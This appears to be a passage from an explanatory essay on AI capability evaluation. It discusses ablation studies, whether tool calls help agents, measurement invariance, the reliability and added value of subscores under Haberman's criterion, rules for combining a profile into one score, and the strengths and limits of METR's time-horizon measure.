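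Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two separate modules exist. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites 1993 work in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced opposite patterns of damage in a small neural network without separate modules. The paper recommends treating such damage as a stress test, not as a demonstration of what a component normally does.

Finding no drop can also mislead. If a conversation fits in the context window, removing the memory store may change nothing because the model can still read the facts. A score that starts near zero also has little room to fall. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers damaged language models and asked them to repeat five phrases. Newer models repeated all five before the damage and lost four on average. Older models repeated at most four before the damage and lost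 only 0.5, but the smaller loss doesn't mean that their ability to repeat was better protected.

### Disabling parts of the model itself

Memory stores and planners are separate pieces of software, but a model's own abilities have no obvious boundaries. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, looked for them in the model's parameters. They chose ten abilities based on CHC theory and used a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every ability, they estimated how much each parameter mattered to the answers:

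importance = |gradient of the error × parameter value|

They then set the most important 1.024% of the parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero and ran the damaged model on ten standard benchmarks. An impact score gives the loss as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing:

impact = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score)

For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 0.75 to 0.70, the impact is 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.10. The table shows some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

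| Disabled ability | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Logical deduction | Factual questions (NQ-Open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.059 |
| Long-term knowledge | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.086 |
| Recall from the text | 0.072 | 0.033 | 0.088 |

These results don't show a clean dissociation. Disabling knowledge harmed arithmetic more than disabling quantitative reasoning did, and every row shows some loss on every benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities. But the ten sets of parameters may also overlap, or may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice questions, because all the questions used to find them were multiple choice. It would be more direct to test each damaged model on all ten sets of questions, since disabling deduction, for example, should lower scores most on the deduction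 questions.

The differences are also small. GSM8K accuracy was 77.3% originally, 74.2% without quantitative reasoning and 73.5% without recall from the text, and chance could easily explain the gap between the last two. The published figures are not fully consistent. On NQ-Open, the accuracies before and after disabling recall imply an impact of 0.33, but the paper lists 0.088.

Heavier damage was less informative. When Kim and colleagues chose the parameters to damage from the whole model, it wrote repetitive nonsense, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to about 10% when they targeted recall and 9% when they targeted quantitative reasoning.

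### Whether the tools solved the problem

An agent that calls a tool and then answers correctly may not have needed the tool. Guo, Yu and colleagues tested this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) using DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open agents that write code to edit images or do calculations. They compared each agent with itself when instructed not to write code, and with a text-only reasoner that had never trained on tool calls.

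Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Overlap is more likely with two alternatives than with one, so the comparison with the same agent is more informative. The table covers only the problems on which the agent called a tool.

| Answer without tools | Answer with tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
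|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% |

Tools corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. Some of these changes may be chance.

The researchers also separated the tool call from its result. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, DeepEyesV2 scored 88.1% with tools and 83.3% without. It scored 87.1% when they kept its code but deleted the output, and 80.2% when they did the reverse. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore seems to come from writing the code, perhaps because that helps the agent work through the question. Thyme's pattern of right and wrong answers, by contrast, depended slightly more on the output.

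Tools did help in some cases. DeepEyesV2's score on TreeBench, a test of understanding real-world images, fell from 41.5% to 33.1% without them. The study covers two agents on questions that a model can often answer by looking at the image, so it provides little evidence about tasks that are impossible without tools, such as running a company's software. But it shows that counting correct answers that involved tool calls is a poor way to measure tool use.

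### Whether an item measures the same thing in every group

Comparing scores across scaffolds, or between people and AI systems, requires measurement invariance. This means that an item measures the same thing in every group, so test-takers with equal ability have the same chance of success whichever group they belong to:

P(success | ability, group) = P(success | ability)

Suppose two agents each have a memory ability of 0, and an item asks what a customer said last week. With one agent's scaffold, the item has a difficulty of 0, so the agent has a 50% chance of success. The other agent's scaffold highlights the customer's message, which lowers the difficulty to −2 and raises the chance of success to 88%. Psychologists call this differential item functioning.

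If the highlighting made every item easier by 2, the results would be the same as if the second agent had a memory ability of 2, so no analysis of those results alone could tell the two explanations apart. Whether the effect of the highlighting counts as bias depends on the purpose of the score. A buyer choosing a complete agent would want the score to include the scaffold's help, but a researcher comparing models would not.

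Uneven changes are easier to detect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the order of item difficulties across translations of a benchmark, and a tester could do the same across scaffolds. If a scaffold makes search questions much easier but leaves questions about contradictory facts as hard as before, the total memory score will mean something different with that scaffold. The usual test for individual items first matches the groups on ability. According to the paper, this is difficult when language itself affects performance. Scaffolds cause the same problem because they also affect performance.

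Invariance can also fail between two models with the same scaffold. Sühr and colleagues argue that developers train models on different data to different degrees, so MMLU may not measure the same thing in all of them. A model with extra training on legal questions could outscore another model overall while being much worse at chemistry.

The problem is greater when the comparison includes people. Asking a person to repeat 50 numbers tests memory, but a language model with the numbers in its context window only has to copy them. The DeepMind protocol tests people and models under the same conditions, which is fair but doesn't ensure that the tasks require the same ability from both.

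Some evidence suggests that test items differ in difficulty for people and language models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to substitute language models for human test-takers. The models can reproduce the order of item difficulties fairly well but get the levels wrong. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 on items whose difficulties ranged from −2 to 2. An error of that size would turn a 50% chance of success into 87% or 13%.

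Those models were imitating people, so the errors don't directly measure how hard the items are for AI systems themselves. To find out, a tester would give the same items to people and AI systems and look for items whose difficulty relative to other items for the same ability differs between the two groups. The tester could then drop those items or estimate their difficulty separately for each group, keeping enough stable items to link the two scales.

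## When separate scores are worth reporting

Exam boards had to decide whether to report separate scores long before AI developers did. Many report a score for each part of a test, called a subscore, as well as the total, because people who fail want to know which subject they did badly in. Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, warn that an inaccurate subscore can lead someone to study the wrong subject, at needless expense. A developer who rebuilds an agent's memory store because of one memory score that was low by chance makes the same mistake.

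### How reliable a difference is

The peaks and dips in a profile are differences between scores, and a difference is usually less reliable than the scores themselves. Suppose reasoning and memory scores each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.9, and they correlate at 0.8. The variance of the difference between them is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. Each score brings an error variance of 0.1, so half of that 0.4 is error and the reliability of the difference is only 0.5. For any two scores with equal variances and equal reliabilities:

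reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Subtracting one score from the other removes much of the ability they share but none of the error. If the scores are normally distributed and their difference has a reliability of 0.5, then compared with the average agent, about one agent in four will seem to lean towards memory when it really leans towards reasoning, or the reverse. Making both tests four times as long would raise the reliability of the difference to 0.8.

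A longer formula covers scores with different variances (v₁ and v₂) and reliabilities (r₁ and r₂), where c is the covariance between them:

reliability of the difference = (v₁ × r₁ + v₂ × r₂ − 2c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

An exercise from ShareStats, a bank of statistics questions, applies the formula to an assertiveness test taken before and after a training course. The two sets of scores have variances of 8 and 7, reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80, and a correlation of 0.65, so their covariance c is about 4.86. The reliability of people's gains is then 1.87 / 5.27, or about 0.36, which is much lower than the reliability of either set of scores. The same can happen when a developer compares agents' memory scores before and after an update.

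Professional tests vary widely in how reliably they measure differences between scores. *Difference score reliabilities within the RIAS-2 and WISC-V* reports that the reliability of differences between broad scores generally runs from 0.23 to 0.95 on the RIAS-2 and from 0.36 to 0.87 on the WISC-V, two prominent intelligence tests.

When the gap between two scores has low reliability, the test can't identify which agents have an unusually large gap. But if nearly every agent scores much lower on memory than on reasoning, that shared gap may still be real.

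Chance also produces larger gaps between the highest and lowest scores when a profile covers more abilities. If an agent has a true success rate of 0.7 on each of ten abilities and is tested on 20 items per ability, its highest and lowest scores will differ by about 0.3 on average.

### Haberman's criterion

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, set out guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. The main one is that a subscore should estimate the true ability in its own subject better than the total score does. A total score can estimate mathematical ability better than the mathematics subscore, even though it includes other subjects, because it rests on many more items and so contains less noise.

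The comparison starts from a crude guess, that everyone's true subscore is the average one. Haberman then calculates what share of that guess's squared error each score would remove. For the subscore, the share equals its reliability. For the total, it is:

share removed = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

Suppose an agent's memory score has a reliability of 0.75, its total score has a reliability of 0.95, and the true values of the two correlate at 0.95. The total removes 0.95² × 0.95, or 86%, of the error in estimating the agent's true memory score, while the observed memory score removes 75%. A buyer who wants to know about memory should therefore use the total. If the true values correlated at 0.80, the total would remove 61% of the error, and the memory score would be worth reporting. The two scores estimate memory equally well when the correlation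 is about 0.89.

Sinharay and colleagues illustrate the method with an exam for primary school teachers, which has 30 questions in each of four subjects. An imaginary candidate scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but has a nearly average total. An estimate from the mathematics score alone starts at the average and moves 85% of the way towards 12, because the score's reliability is 0.85. That gives 13.1. An estimate from the total gives 18.3. Haberman also proposed combining the two:

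estimate = average subscore + a × (subscore − its average) + b × (total − its average)

For this exam, a is 0.62 and b is 0.11, so the candidate's combined estimate is 14.4. The table shows how much error each kind of estimate removes.

| Subject | From the subscore | From the total | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
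| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Only the mathematics subscore passes. The combined estimate is the most accurate in every subject, but it is harder to explain, because a candidate's reading answers affect the reported science score. It also makes profiles flatter, which would partly hide an unusual weakness in an agent.

### How often subscores pass

Most subscores on educational tests fail Haberman's criterion for being worth reporting. Sinharay and colleagues cite a survey of 25 tests in use, 16 of which had no subscore that passed. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, reports an analysis of 94 subtests in which only 16 added any information to the total score. Those 16 were either long or measured fairly distinct abilities. In simulations, subscores generally needed about 20 items each to be worth reporting, and their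 correlations with one another had to be below about 0.85 after correcting for unreliability.

Sinharay and colleagues also show that acting on short subscores is risky, because a difference between them often doesn't reappear on a similar test. They divided the mathematics and science questions from the teachers' exam into three roughly equivalent forms, each with ten questions per subject. Of the 384 candidates who looked strong in mathematics and weak in science on one form, only 68% scored higher in mathematics than in science on either of the other forms. Of the 373 who showed the opposite pattern, only about half did better in science on the other forms.

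Even when experts identify separate skills, a test may not support separate scores. An expert committee identified seven areas of performance for a test of computer and information literacy, but factor analysis found a single factor, and the test now reports only an overall score. Personality questionnaires need fewer questions to produce reliable separate scores. One inventory has 30 subscales of eight items each, with an average reliability of 0.75. Sinharay and colleagues attribute this to the questionnaires' focus on narrow traits, whereas a subject like mathematics includes algebra, geometry and more. By the same reasoning, a score for recalling a customer's stated preferences should need fewer items than a score for "memory".

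A subscore can also fail because it makes up most of the total. A reading test for ten-year-olds had 55 items on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The word subscore had a reliability of 0.85, but the total removed 87% of the error in estimating the true word score, because the true total was almost the same as the true word score. AI benchmarks can be similarly unbalanced. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports that questions on biological concepts dominate ARC-Easy, a science benchmark that also covers physics, chemistry and geography. If a biology subscore failed on ARC-Easy, that would mean only that the total is largely a biology score.

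### Applying the criterion to agents

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies Haberman's criterion to AI benchmarks, although it would not be difficult. A tester could divide the items into two equivalent sets and run the same agents on both. The memory score passes if memory scores on one set correlate more strongly with memory scores on the other set than with total scores on the other set. In the short teachers' forms, the science score failed this check because it had a correlation of 0.42 with the science score on the other form and 0.50 with the total score on that form.

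If a total score measured the general factor perfectly, a benchmark would pass when its reliability was higher than its loading on that factor. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues found therefore give rough thresholds for reliability of 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, 0.83 for Terminal-Bench and 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

Some AI benchmarks have thousands of questions, so they may meet this standard better than school exams do. Benchmarks made of agent tasks that take hours are less likely to, because few testers can run hundreds of these tasks for each ability.

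The number of agents matters as well as the number of items. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method uses sample estimates without allowing for sampling error. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to account for that error with standard statistical tests. The teachers' exam had several thousand candidates, but with 30 unrelated agents, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.50 runs from 0.17 to 0.73, so a tester could not distinguish it from 0.42.

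### Three ways to combine a profile

Many readers of a profile still want an overall score, and the rule for combining the separate scores can determine which agent ranks first. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by how many there are. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n scores, so three scores require a cube root. The minimum is the lowest score.

| Agent | Reasoning | Planning | Memory | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
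|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| H | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Agent G has the higher arithmetic mean, but agent H is ahead under the other two rules. The right rule depends on how far strengths can make up for weaknesses in the work. The geometric mean allows an amount of compensation between those of the other two rules.

The geometric mean works only if zero on the scale means a complete lack of the ability. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change the differences between agents, but it puts G ahead again, at 1.63 against 1.60. Ability estimates from item response theory have no natural zero, so they shouldn't go into a geometric mean. Even on a scale with a true zero, a single zero score makes the whole mean zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*, so their geometric means would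 both be zero, although GPT-5's total was more than twice as high.

The minimum is especially sensitive to noise. The agent with ten equal abilities of 0.7 would have a minimum of about 0.54 on average, because the lowest score is usually one that chance has pushed below the true ability. Testing more abilities with 20 items each would lower the minimum further without any change in the agent.

### Totals that reflect one ability and totals that add up parts

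Statisticians call a total score reflective if its parts are all signs of a single underlying ability. In a vocabulary test, each word gives evidence of the same knowledge, so results on different words should correlate, and replacing ten words with ten similar ones doesn't change what the score means. The Epoch Capabilities Index treats benchmarks this way.

A formative total adds up things that are useful together, whether or not they have a common cause. A household's weekly shopping bill is an example. The prices of bread and soap may move independently, but the household has to pay both. Low correlations between the parts don't invalidate a formative total, but dropping a part changes what the total means. The choice of parts and weights therefore needs its own justification, which a factor analysis can't provide.

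Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes totals of this kind for particular professions in its *Capability Indexes Methodology*. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the profession's real tasks. The table shows three of its indexes.

| Capability | Finance and accounting | Strategy and operations | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 25% | 25% | 30% |
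| Multi-step office work | 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Using business software | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Reasoning | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Not inventing facts | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Long documents | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two models have the same scores, except that one is 20 points better at using business software and the other is 20 points better at reasoning. The first leads by 7 points on the strategy index, but the second leads by 2 points on the legal index.

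How often lawyers use a skill is an imperfect guide to its importance, because a lawyer may rarely need one and still lose a case without it. The knowledge and invented-facts scores also come from the same benchmark, which supplies 45% of the legal index, so a flaw in that benchmark would affect both scores.

Haberman's criterion helps decide which scores to report separately, but not which abilities to include in the total. A memory score may be too noisy to report separately and still belong in a formative total, because a job can require memory even if memory scores correlate strongly with reasoning scores.

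### The case for one number

A single number is easier to understand and to follow over time than separate scores. The best-known example for agents is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley. It is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version of the measure that ended in May 2026. Several software engineers, typically about four, attempted each of 228 tasks, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded, using the geometric mean. For 29% of the tasks, it used an expert's value instead. METR then fitted a curve to each AI system's results:

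log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

This is close to the basic item response formula, with human time as the measure of difficulty. The log-odds are zero when the chance of success is 50%, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of a/b. If a is 3, b is 0.5 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. On the same curve, the system has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a human about nine minutes.

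The length of task that AI models can complete conveys the pace of progress more directly than a profile with ten scores could. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed this length doubling every four months for leading models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

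The pace is also the most robust part of the result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data with different treatments of the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizon also agrees with other general measures. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that the logarithm of the time horizon correlated strongly with the Epoch Capabilities Index until METR's earlier tasks became too easy for the best models.

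### What the time horizon leaves out

The horizon of a particular model is much less certain than the trend. When ErnestScribbler counted people's failed attempts as well as their successes, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few long tasks at the time, with only 31 of eight hours or more in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

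Equal steps on the scale don't mean equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

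Nguyen and Fithian's data also suggest that the chance of success depends on more than the time a task takes humans and a single ability score for each system. If it depended only on those two numbers, and each run were independent, all of a system's runs on a given task would have the same result in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Some tasks may be harder for every system than their length suggests, and some may suit one system's particular strengths.

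In other fields, how long a task takes people can be a poor guide to how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak correlation between human completion time and AI success at understanding videos, and later work that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A reader who saw only the time horizon would not expect either result.

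Companies' own figures suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), a commentator's analysis, compares time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison converts one index into another.

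### Uses that need a profile

Even an accurate overall score can't answer some questions. Epoch AI, for example, asks whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every field. Developers of open models might concentrate their limited resources on coding and neglect other valuable work. An overall score dominated by coding would then understate the gap, and only separate scores could show that it differs between fields.

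Learning during use is another ability worth scoring separately. Epoch AI's EBR-bench has an AI play a long, complicated board game repeatedly. The models it tested played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all with practice. Safety testers need to know about this ability in particular, because a system that can learn after release may become more capable than it was when they tested it.

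Separate scores help match an agent to a job when the candidates have different strengths and the job depends heavily on some of those strengths. The six systems that Prunty and colleagues compared mostly did not meet the first condition, which is why one of them came first for every activity. A buyer can quickly check whether separate scores matter by ranking the candidates under several plausible sets of weights. If the same agent always comes first by a clear margin, the profile won't affect the choice.

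Haberman's criterion describes a whole population of agents, while a developer locating a fault is looking for an exception. If memory normally rises and falls with the other abilities, the total score will usually predict it well, but not in an agent whose memory store has just broken. The developer then needs a memory score even if it would fail the criterion for agents in general.

That score will still be noisy. Of the 6,035 candidates in the teachers' exam who scored in roughly the bottom quarter for science on one ten-question form, 34% scored above that level on a second form and 49% on a third. A developer can guard against this by giving the agent a short test of every ability, then testing the lowest-scoring one again with a longer set of new items. If memory still scores low, the developer can replace the memory store and rerun the same items to see whether the store was the cause.
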